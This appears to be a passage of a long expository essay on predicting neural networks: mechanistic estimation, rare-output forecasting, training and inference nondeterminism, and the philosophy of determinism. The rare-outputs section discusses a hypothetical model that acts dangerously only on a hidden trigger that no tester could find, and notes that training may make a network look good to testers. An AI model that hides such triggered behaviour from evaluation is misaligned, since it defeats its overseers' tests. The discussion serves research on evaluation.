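Wu and colleagues suggest cellular automata as one place to test the principle. In one of these, Rule 30, a cell's average value is easy to calculate if the starting row is random. Changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next value. Over many steps, changing the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always changes that later cell too. Since that starting cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, every later cell has an average of exactly ½. We therefore know the average after a million steps, even though no one has a shortcut for calculating individual cells in the middle of the pattern.

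Rule 146 is harder to calculate. After one step from a random row, 3/8 of the cells are 1. If we assume that neighbouring cells are independent, we get 35% for the second step, but the true figure is 9/32, or about 28%. The cells aren't independent because neighbours depend on some of the same starting cells. The principle implies that there is a way to correct such errors at every later step with no more work than sampling.

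### Trained networks

So far, cumulant propagation works well only when the weights are random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and a method that stops at K = 3 leaves them out. ARC proposes using advice that identifies which of them to track. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part.

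ARC hopes to build this advice during training, using a second program that monitors each update and takes no longer than the training itself, which would roughly double the total computation. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights is trained. ARC could put the important information into the advice but could not yet process that information fast enough in all cases.

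The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one researcher's personal account, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has no competitive estimate for the 432-weight network in its AlgZoo collection.

A mechanistic estimate can also be used for training, by adjusting the weights to improve the network's estimated performance instead of its average performance over a batch of examples. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same amount of computation, possibly because the smaller network's weights stopped being random. They report that Fischer and colleagues had already used averages and covariances to train small networks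 on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. The approach therefore has some use once training begins, but nobody has shown that it beats ordinary training.

Another difficulty is that no formula describes real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, whereas Wu and colleagues assume inputs that follow a bell curve. The June 2026 post suggests estimating the distribution of real inputs from samples, then calculating what the network does with that distribution. Its author thinks it is safe to learn about the world from samples because nothing has optimized the world to fool us, but training may have optimized a network to look good to its testers. ARC had spent very little time on this problem.

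### Doubts about the general claim

Some of the published doubts come from ARC's own researchers. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed requirements for a good estimator of this kind, including that simple facts about a problem should not predict the estimator's errors. For the problem of averaging a product of correlated bell-curve variables, they proved that finding a linear estimator that meets this requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They suspected that the same is true of every estimator that meets it. Under some assumptions, they could efficiently meet an approximate version of the requirement, so the hardness of the exact version does not rule out useful estimates in general.

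Cryptography raises a more general doubt. Most cryptographers believe a network's weights could be scrambled so that reading them reveals nothing more than running the network would. If that were done, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would help. The June 2026 post accepts this and gives it as a reason to watch the training process instead. Even if that works, it would help only people with access to the training process, not outsiders who download the finished weights.

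The Alignment Research Center's blog also features a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, about obstacles to the plan.

### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small transformers. One method, importance sampling, still runs the model, but on inputs chosen to make the output more likely. It corrects for that choice by weighting each result by p/q, where p is the input's normal probability and q is its probability in the test. Suppose a word that triggers the output appears in one prompt in a million. If the tester puts it in half of the test prompts, each of those prompts gets a weight of two millionths, and the estimate correctly comes out at one in a million.

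The other approach runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its internal state just before the output. It fits a simple distribution to these states and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the rare output. This uses more information from inside the model, and it can give a probability above zero even if the output never occurs in the sample.

Wu and Hilton found that, for the models they tested, importance sampling, which runs the network on carefully chosen inputs, gave better estimates than extrapolating from internal states. They scored each method with a loss that is lower for better estimates, and reported two sets of results, each averaged over eight kinds of text. Two versions of importance sampling had losses between 2.2 and 3.3, and two versions of the internal-state method had losses between 3.8 and 6.1. A constant guess had losses of 6.5 and 6.9.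 The best version of importance sampling varied with the kind of text.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input. The internal-state approach tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats parts of the internal state as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

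The paper's own method estimates the probability of a rare output by multiplying the probabilities of a series of easier steps. If there are six steps and each has a probability of one in ten given the step before, the output has a probability of one in a million. A program can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of cases.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare outputs without looking inside the model. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will produce an unwanted output, and they study how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more prompts. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁵ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000, and the trend continues, it will be about 10⁻³ among 100,000. Developers can apply this method to the largest models because it only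 requires running them.

Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the test prompts resembling those the model receives later. It would fail for a model that ARC describes, which behaves dangerously only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. No tester could write that prompt, so the behaviour would not affect the trend. Importance sampling would fail for the same reason. A mechanistic estimate could in principle detect the part of the network that checks the factors, but no existing method can do this for a large language model.

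Developers still rely on behavioural tests when deciding whether to release a model. These tests can reveal a problem only if it occurs often enough to appear during testing.

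## How small differences in training, arithmetic and input change the outcome

Behavioural tests help only if a network later does what it did in the test. An exact copy given the same input will do so, but in practice something usually differs slightly, such as the last digit of a sum or a word in the prompt. The difference can stay small or grow until the two runs have little in common.

### How fast a small difference grows

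A system depends sensitively on its starting state if two nearly identical starts lead to very different states later on. In the simplest case, a small difference between two runs grows by the same factor at every step, so its size after t steps is

d(t) = d(0)·e^(λt)

Mathematicians call the rate λ the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, the runs separate, and if it is negative, they draw together.

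Suppose a difference of 10⁻⁷ doubles every 100 steps, so λ is ln(2)/100, or about 0.0069. The difference needs log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23.3 doublings to reach size 1, which takes about 2,300 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 1,000 steps, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings.

Sensitive dependence makes prediction hard because we don't know the starting state precisely enough, while computational irreducibility makes it hard because of the amount of computation required. A system can have either problem without the other. For example, we can repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time. After n steps, a starting number x becomes the fractional part of 2ⁿ·x, so we can calculate the result without working through the steps in between. Yet a small error in x can still ruin the prediction,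 because after 12 steps 0.2 gives 0.2 again, while 0.2001 gives about 0.61. In Rule 30, we know the starting row exactly, so the obstacle is the amount of computation.

Sensitive dependence matters when someone wants to use one run to predict another that differs slightly. It doesn't prevent anyone from replaying the same run, because the network's file gives its starting weights exactly.

Gradient descent can make small differences between training runs grow. With the loss ½Sx² and learning rate η, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so the difference between two runs is multiplied by the same factor. On a ridge, where the loss curves downward, the curvature S is negative and the runs move apart. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of −0.7, the factor is 1.007, which doubles a difference about every 100 steps.

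### Two copies of the same training run

Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. For example, suppose the network with a single mode, whose output is a·b·x, has to learn a·b = 1. Training from a = b = 0.001 ends at a = b = 1, and training from a = b = −0.001 ends at a = b = −1. Both trained networks compute the same function, but halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the loss is ½.

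Researchers call this rise a loss barrier. To measure it, they blend the weights θ and θ′ of two trained networks in different proportions and look for the largest excess loss:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

A barrier near zero means that the two networks are in the same valley of the loss.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used a similar barrier in the error rate to find out when training settles on a valley. They trained copies of a network from identical starting weights but showed them the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. For all but the smallest network, blending two trained copies produced error rates as bad as random guessing. But copies of ResNet-20, an image classifier, ended in the same valley if they shared the first 3% of training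 on CIFAR-10. Copies of the larger ResNet-50 had to share the first 20% on ImageNet. Giving the copies a full-length training run after they separated made no difference in the networks where the researchers tried this, so the copies that separated later didn't end in the same valley merely because they had less time to diverge.

The random order kept pushing the copies apart throughout this experiment, which made it hard to tell how much of the divergence came from sensitive dependence. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all the randomness. Both copies received the same pictures in the same order, and they ended up identical if neither was disturbed. They then changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen moment.

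For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change equal to 0.01% of the size of the starting weights led to a large barrier when made at the very start of training. Changing a single weight was enough, though this was a much smaller disturbance than ordinary hardware noise. The same changes led to much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the size of the starting weights produced a barrier.

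As the example with a and b shows, a barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the weights, compared the internal outputs that the two networks produced for the same pictures, and measured the barrier again after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. Reordering didn't lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers also had less similar internal outputs. The copies had probably learned different functions, although a better method of matching neurons might still show that some are equivalent.

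In these runs, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for large and small disturbances were almost indistinguishable. An engineer therefore can't use a single Lyapunov exponent to predict how long two training runs will stay close.

Networks that had already been trained were much more stable. In one test of fine-tuning (training a finished network further on a new task), the final weights were 39.4 units apart after a tiny disturbance and 40.4 after one a thousand times larger, and the barrier was zero in both cases. But more training doesn't always make a network more stable. On two language tasks, the BERT language model that had trained the longest produced the largest barriers in fine-tuning.

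### The edge between success and failure

Small changes in the settings of a training run can also decide whether it works. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 272 weights and gave each of its two layers its own learning rate. For a single picture, he tried up to about 17 million combinations of learning rates and coloured each one by whether the loss settled down or grew without limit. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the two colours. New detail kept appearing as the scale shrank by more than ten powers of ten, which is the property that makes a shape a fractal.

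The boundary's fractal dimension, D, indicates how much setting the learning rates more precisely would help. Covering the boundary with small squares of side r takes a number of squares proportional to r^(−D). Each square has area r², so the area in which an error of size r could change the outcome is proportional to r^(2−D). For a smooth curve, D is 1, and setting the learning rates ten times more precisely removes 90% of the uncertain area. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends Sohl-Dickstein's work to GPT-type transformers, gives dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98 for his boundaries. When D is 1.98, the same improvement removes less than 5% of the uncertain area.

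The boundary was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a deep linear network. Such a network can have an exact formula for its learning curve when the steps are tiny, but the steps near the boundary are large. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that even a simple loss with an added cosine ripple can have a fractal boundary, if the ripple is strong enough that the loss curves downward in places.

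Away from the boundary, slightly different learning rates lead to the same outcome. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that parts of the boundary must be smooth. If the input layer's learning rate is very small, only the output layer learns, and its training has a known formula. But engineers can't just stay far from the boundary, because the best settings are typically close to it.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

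Networks from different training runs can disagree about individual inputs and still be equally accurate overall. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the highest-scoring runs exceeded 95%.

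Jordan then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half beat the average run on the other half by only 0.02 points, so the lucky seeds had not produced better networks.

Errors on different pictures turned out to be almost independent of each other. One picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Suppose εᵢ is the share of networks that get picture i wrong. If all n errors are independent, the variance of the test score is

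(1/n²)·Σ εᵢ·(1 − εᵢ)

This formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the 0.149 that Jordan observed. From the remainder he estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures varied by only 0.033 points.

For tasks with two possible answers, the spread can even be predicted without repeating the training. Jordan relies on an earlier finding that if 30% of networks call a picture a cat, about 30% of such pictures really are cats. Let q be the share of networks that choose the first answer. That answer is right with probability q, in which case a share 1 − q of the networks is wrong. Otherwise a share q is wrong. The average error is therefore 2q(1 − q), while the variance of each error is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging over n pictures gives

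variance of the test score ≈ average error/(2n)

With an error rate of 2% and 10,000 pictures, the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points. Across 511 binary classification tasks made from CIFAR-10, the predictions matched the measured standard deviations very closely.

The random seed can determine how a network classifies a particular picture while hardly affecting the network's overall accuracy. Accuracy is an average, and central flows and scaling laws also predict averages, which can stay steady when the details change.

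Jordan found two exceptions. He fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each, and estimated that the larger version's true accuracy varied by 2.08 points, ten times as much as the smaller version's. Accuracy also varied more when the test pictures differed in kind from the training pictures. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the estimated spread rose from 0.034 points on ordinary test pictures to 0.257 points on a collection of sketches.

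### Skills that depend on the seed

Sometimes almost no network scores close to the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, because some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not.

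Small differences in training can make a gradual change look like a sudden one. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% as networks get larger, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one network of each size might see this jump, see it at a different size, or miss it.

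Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from a finished one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and output weights with random ones, then trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A model three times larger learned the format with every seed.

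The two groups were still visible when the researchers measured the loss on the questions instead of the share of correct answers. But the distribution of the ordinary training loss across models had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the two groups.

In another of their experiments, networks turned statements into questions. In English, "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A network that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would instead begin with "Can". All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules. With six layers and one mixture of data, most of the 80 networks followed the English rule every time on the test sentences, but some never did.

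*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied checkpoints from ten full training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a small language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required. Larger models are more likely to learn a given skill, so this randomness may disappear for skills well within their reach. It would remain for skills that the largest models can only just learn, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict.

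### Sums that depend on their order

A finished network with fixed weights can also give different answers to the same prompt. One reason is that computers round the result of each addition. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078
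(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

The exact sum, 1.0043, is slightly closer to 1.0078. In the second line, neither small number is large enough to change the 1 by itself, so the result stays 1.

Such an error usually has no visible effect. But at temperature zero, it can change which token the model picks if the two most probable tokens are almost tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different system setup, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it picked "have" instead. The different choice then affects every later token.

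In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

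According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations in a typical forward pass don't depend on which of a graphics processor's cores finishes first. The lab therefore disagrees with engineers, who often blame varying outputs on cores that may finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same numbers each time.

The main cause is other people's requests. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To stay fast, the software divides its sums among the cores differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. No text passes between users. Someone who knew every request on the server could in principle reproduce the result, but each user knows only their own.

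The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires changing the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (matrix multiplication, attention and a rescaling step called normalization). After these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, the new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the software was not yet fully optimized. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, have since built on this method.

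Doing the arithmetic with more digits also reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always at temperature zero. On the AIME'24 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviations were 1.04 and 0.12 points. Extra digits make rounding errors smaller and so less likely to change the winning token, but they don't guarantee identical answers. The researchers suggest storing weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing the arithmetic in 32.

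### What exact replay requires

For an exact replay, the description must include the number format and the order of every addition that involves rounding. In practice this means recording the type and number of processors, the software version and the batch size at each step, unless the software keeps the order the same for every batch size. Even with such software, a different processor or software version may give different numbers.

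Replaying training exactly requires further records, including the order of the data and any random changes to the examples. A seed alone may not be enough. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that MiniGo, a program that learns the board game Go, needed noticeably different amounts of training to reach the same standard even when the seed was fixed. Large training jobs sometimes combine updates from many processors in whatever order they arrive. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a common method of computing gradients for attention also depends on which core finishes first, and avoiding this slows it down considerably. The identical copies that Kwok and colleagues produced show that training can be replayed exactly, at least for small networks.

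Rounding can also disrupt training directly. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates a model's answers and another updates its weights. If the two round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same token, so the second program updates the weights using answers that its own version of the model would have produced more or less often. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. It didn't collapse when the two programs produced identical numbers, or when the researchers applied a standard correction for the mismatch.

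### Replies from outside the network

Exact replay of a network still leaves open what users, tools and other agents will send it. Let xₜ be everything an agent has read by turn t, yₜ its next action, and oₜ the reply that comes back. Then

yₜ = f(xₜ)
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ followed by yₜ and oₜ

A complete description of the network fixes f, including any seed, but it doesn't fix oₜ.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs less than $200. A test copy of the agent reads a price of $210 and buys nothing. A minute later the airline lowers the price to $190, and the original buys the ticket, even though its weights and arithmetic are identical to the copy's. A busy server can have the same effect by delaying the agent until the price has changed.

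A developer who records every reply can replay the run exactly afterwards to help find out what went wrong. But the replies have to arrive before anyone can record them, so this isn't a prediction. The record is also of limited use for testing a new version of the model, because the new version may search for a phrase that the record has no results for.

When the replies come from another neural network, a predictor who has both descriptions can run the two networks together. This works for a closed group of agents, but not once one of them reads a live website or writes to a person, because the predictor would then also need a description of the website's owner or that person.

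These differences are more likely to change a run the longer it lasts. If each reply has a 2% chance of differing enough to change the agent's next action, two runs have a 36% chance of still matching after 50 turns and less than a 2% chance after 200. This calculation assumes the replies are independent and measures only whether the actions match. Two agents can read different search results and still buy the same ticket, so matching outcomes may be much more common than matching runs.

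Small differences can grow more in longer answers, even without outside replies. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and in bfloat16 the length of their answers to the same AIME'24 problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens across the 12 setups. For the two ordinary models, which were limited to 2,048 tokens, the variation was about 120 and 210 tokens. The reasoning models also had more near-ties between tokens, so length is not the only explanation. In an agent run, outside replies add to this variation, and exact arithmetic removes only the part that comes from rounding.

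Some predictions hold whatever replies an agent receives. An agent with no means of payment can't buy a ticket, however persuasive a website is. Developers can also run an agent many times in realistic situations to estimate how often something happens. If 3 of 1,000 runs end in a harmful action, the estimated rate is 0.3%, with a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. That rate won't hold if someone controls a web page the agent reads and keeps rewriting it until the harmful action occurs.

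## What follows from saying that outcomes are fixed by initial conditions and laws

An agent's weights fix its behaviour only in combination with everything it reads, since a web page can change what the agent does. If we count those inputs as part of the initial conditions, then the initial conditions and the laws fix every output. People draw conclusions from this about what a network can do, what explains its outputs and whom to blame for them, but most of these conclusions need another premise.

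### What the claim says

Determinism is the claim that the state of a system at one time, together with the laws it follows, entails every later state. If the state and the laws are as described, it would be a contradiction for the later states to differ. For a program with starting state s₀ and a rule F for one step,

sₜ = F(F(…F(s₀)…))

with F applied t times. Steward, in *What is Determinism?*, calls the version for the whole world the entailment definition. She describes it as more or less standard among philosophers who write about free will, though she argues against it.

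The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the starting state must be perfectly definite and that the laws must hold at all times and places. It also reports Ismael's argument that the description must include the condition that nothing else exists that could interfere. For a neural network, a hardware fault that flips one bit during a run would be such interference.

In many physical theories, the present state determines the past as well as the future. A neural network's output usually doesn't determine its input, because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The loan network gives −2.5 for both (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), so nobody can tell from that output which input produced it.

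Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that some events will happen whatever anyone does. The loan network rejects an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.7. If the applicant first pays the debt down to 0.4, the output rises from −0.6 to 0.3 and the network approves the loan. The same weights determine the output in both cases, but the result still depends on what the applicant does.

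Even if initial conditions and laws entail an outcome, we may be unable to predict, control or explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that for people and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all", since parts of a world without deterministic laws could still be highly predictable. Control means being able to change an outcome by changing something within reach. Clairaut could predict a comet without being able to move it, and an operator with a working off switch can stop a model even if its next word is unpredictable. The encyclopedia also gives the example of Ted, who fetches a beer when a football game comes on. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that he will, but someone who asks why he went to the fridge is probably looking for a reason such as his thirst.

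### Whether a full trace explains an output

Hempel and Oppenheim's well-known theory of explanation, from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), makes entailment much more important, because on this theory explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions that came before it. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises, because the glass warms and expands first, and the mercury then expands more than the glass. The event follows from the laws of expansion, the low heat conductivity of glass, and the fact that someone put the thermometer into hot water.

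Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for explaining an event. The description of the event must follow logically from the explanation, and the explanation must contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation, and be true. A prediction has the same logical form, except that we make the deduction before we know about the event. They therefore call an explanation fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" is incomplete, since many cars have blowouts without overturning.

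A full execution trace records every number that a network computes to produce an output. For the refused applicant, it shows brackets of 0.3 and 1.2 and an output of −0.6. The trace meets all four requirements if we count the weights and the input as the conditions and the reliable behaviour of the chip as the law. The weights, input and rules existed before the run, so someone could also have deduced the output in advance on another machine. The best argument that a trace explains an output is that the deduction has no gaps. Any other explanation of the output has to agree with the trace, and anyone who doubts a step can check it.

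The best argument against this is that a deduction can be valid without explaining anything. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's example is a flagpole and its shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and we can deduce either length from the other. But the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round. Similarly, assuming that incomes can't be negative, someone who knows the loan network, the debt of 0.7 and the output of −0.6 can deduce that the applicant's income was 1, but the output doesn't explain that income.

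A trace also doesn't show which steps made a difference to the outcome. An applicant who knows the rule "refuse anyone whose debt is more than half their income" knows what to change, and the rule covers every other applicant with a positive income. A person could work out this rule by changing the numbers and running the network again, but the explanation would then come from comparing runs, and a trace records only one.

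Whether a trace is a good explanation therefore depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer looking for a rounding error needs the trace, whereas the applicant needs to know the rule. For a language model that performs billions of operations per token, a trace alone will rarely answer the questions people ask about its behaviour.

### Facts that only a simulation can derive

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if we can derive it from the system's external conditions and the rule by which its small parts change, but only by simulating the system. For a closed deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. For an open system, such as an agent on the internet, the external conditions also include everything that comes in later.

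His main example is the Game of Life. In each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. We can prove without a simulation that a square of four live cells never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and survives, while each dead cell next to the square has at most two, so it stays dead.

Another pattern, the R pentomino, starts with five live cells and has six after one step and seven after two. The only way Bedau knew to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable arrangement that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from a few gliders that keep moving away.

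Under this definition, an outcome can be completely determined even if there is no shortcut to predicting it. The R pentomino's starting state determines that it stops growing, because this result can be derived from that state. But if every derivation is a simulation, there is no shortcut. Bedau says that even a calculator with the powers of Laplace's intelligence would have to simulate the pattern, though it would do so much faster than we can.

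One objection is that the boundary between simulation and other kinds of derivation is unclear. Baker's *Emergence and Simulation* examines the definition using the same example. Simulating the first 1,103 steps doesn't prove that the pattern will never grow again. That also requires an argument like the one about the square, which covers all future steps at once. So the derivation combines simulation with ordinary proof. One answer is to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a fact requires.

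*Strengthening Weak Emergence* also reports Wilson's objection that weak emergence is only about what we can know. Bedau meant it to be a fact about which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. But he says he has no proof that the R pentomino's fate can't be derived without simulation, and that such claims rest on empirical support. Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, since specialists overlooked one for the powers of 2.

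### Unpredictable choices and free ones

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram uses irreducibility to explain why people seem to choose freely. He suggests that the parts of the brain follow definite laws but that their overall behaviour is an irreducible computation. If so, nobody can predict a person's decision without a calculation about as long as the person's own thinking. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, likewise argues that people can't know their decisions before thinking them through, whether or not the process is deterministic. He proposes a test for free will and says that any person or machine that passes it will tend to believe it has free will.

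The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. Long-range weather is also unpredictable, but nobody thinks it makes free choices. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept the objection and look for something closer to actual freedom. Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Some defend it by arguing that a person can be the source of a decision that earlier events determined.

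Krumm and Müller imagine a cook named John who sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup because he is thinking of his late Canadian wife. One evening, scientists scan him and his apartment perfectly and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates his morning. Nobody can open the safe before breakfast, so the simulation can't affect what he does. It might finish half an hour before he decides, or days later. Krumm and Müller argue that the timing makes no difference to whether he chose freely, so a definition of free choice that only rules out a faster prediction is inadequate.

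Suppose a simulation correctly predicts what John will choose for breakfast. If it did so through a completely different calculation, with nothing corresponding to his thoughts about his wife, John might doubt that those thoughts were the source of his choice. If every successful simulation has to represent them, then John, understood as this pattern of thoughts and feelings, is involved every time someone derives his decision. This is called computational sourcehood.

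To make the idea precise, they let T be a Turing machine that stands for John and U a universal machine that reproduces T's output from a description of T. U simulates T if there is a simple function φ and a schedule τ such that

state of T at step t = φ(state of U at step τ(t))

for every step t. We can then read off everything T does, in order, from what happens inside U.

The function φ has to be simple, because a sufficiently complicated one could perform all of T's computation without any contribution from U. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem when they matched neural networks to algorithms.

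Krumm and Müller first conjectured that every universal machine simulates every other machine in this way, but they found a counterexample. Suppose a machine computes a large prime number, discards it and prints nothing. For an input of 20 symbols, this would be the 1,048,576th prime. A universal machine U could recognize the first machine's description and stop immediately, which gives the same output without computing any primes.

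Krumm and Müller then weakened the conjecture to say that each universal machine simulates infinitely many others. Those others could all be trivial variants of one machine, so a later version requires the machines to be sufficiently diverse. They could not settle the conjecture.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that John has free will, because the conjecture is about Turing machines in general. If it is true, an ordinary payroll program could be the source of its outputs in the same sense. The loan network also shows that a system can fail to be the source of its outputs. We can predict its decision for anyone with a positive income by comparing the debt with half the income, without computing either of the network's two brackets.

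### Announcing a forecast to the system it is about

Some philosophers have argued that a deterministic system can be unpredictable even to someone with unlimited computing power. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future. One of his arguments used Gödel's theorem that certain mathematical systems cannot prove their own consistency. He suggested that a computer couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this kind about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009) that an engineer could build a computer that answers all such questions with an error message, so its responses to them would be easy to predict.

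They find a better argument implicit in Donald MacKay's work from the 1960s and stated more explicitly by Michael Scriven and others. It depends on revealing the forecast to a system that acts against it, like the program in the opening section that reads "yes" or "no" and prints the other. A numerical version reads a forecast P of its own output, which must be 0 or 1, and prints 1 − P. If it receives no forecast, it prints 0.

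| Forecast the program reads | Output | Was that forecast correct? | Correct sealed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| None | 0 | – | 0 |

Suppose a program takes a forecast P of its own output, either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 − P. No forecast announced to the program can be correct, because neither 0 nor 1 satisfies P = 1 − P. But the forecaster can announce 0 to the program, write 1 on a sealed piece of paper, and know for certain that the written forecast is correct.

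Whether an announced forecast can be correct depends on how the program responds to it. If the program printed whatever forecast it read, every announced forecast would be correct. If the forecast were instead a probability P that the program would print 1, and the program then printed 1 with probability 1 − P, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

Rummens and Cuypers point out that the program needs no free will, and that knowing more about it doesn't help the forecaster. Faster computing doesn't help either, as long as the forecaster has to announce the forecast early enough for the program to react. They conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only for an observer outside the universe, since a forecast made inside it can affect what happens. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues instead that the paradox implies nothing about whether deterministic systems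 are predictable. The sealed forecasts support this objection for the two-output program, because the forecaster knows what will happen and only lacks a true answer to announce.

Keeping a forecast secret from a program doesn't help if the program can compute the forecast itself. Lloyd used an argument of this kind, based on Turing's halting proof, that also applies to decisions with a time limit. Suppose a general method could predict any program's decision within a time limit T. We could write a program that applies this method to its own description and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If the method finishes in time, it will be wrong about this program. So any method that is always right must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out predicting many particular programs quickly.

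### Three common claims about AI

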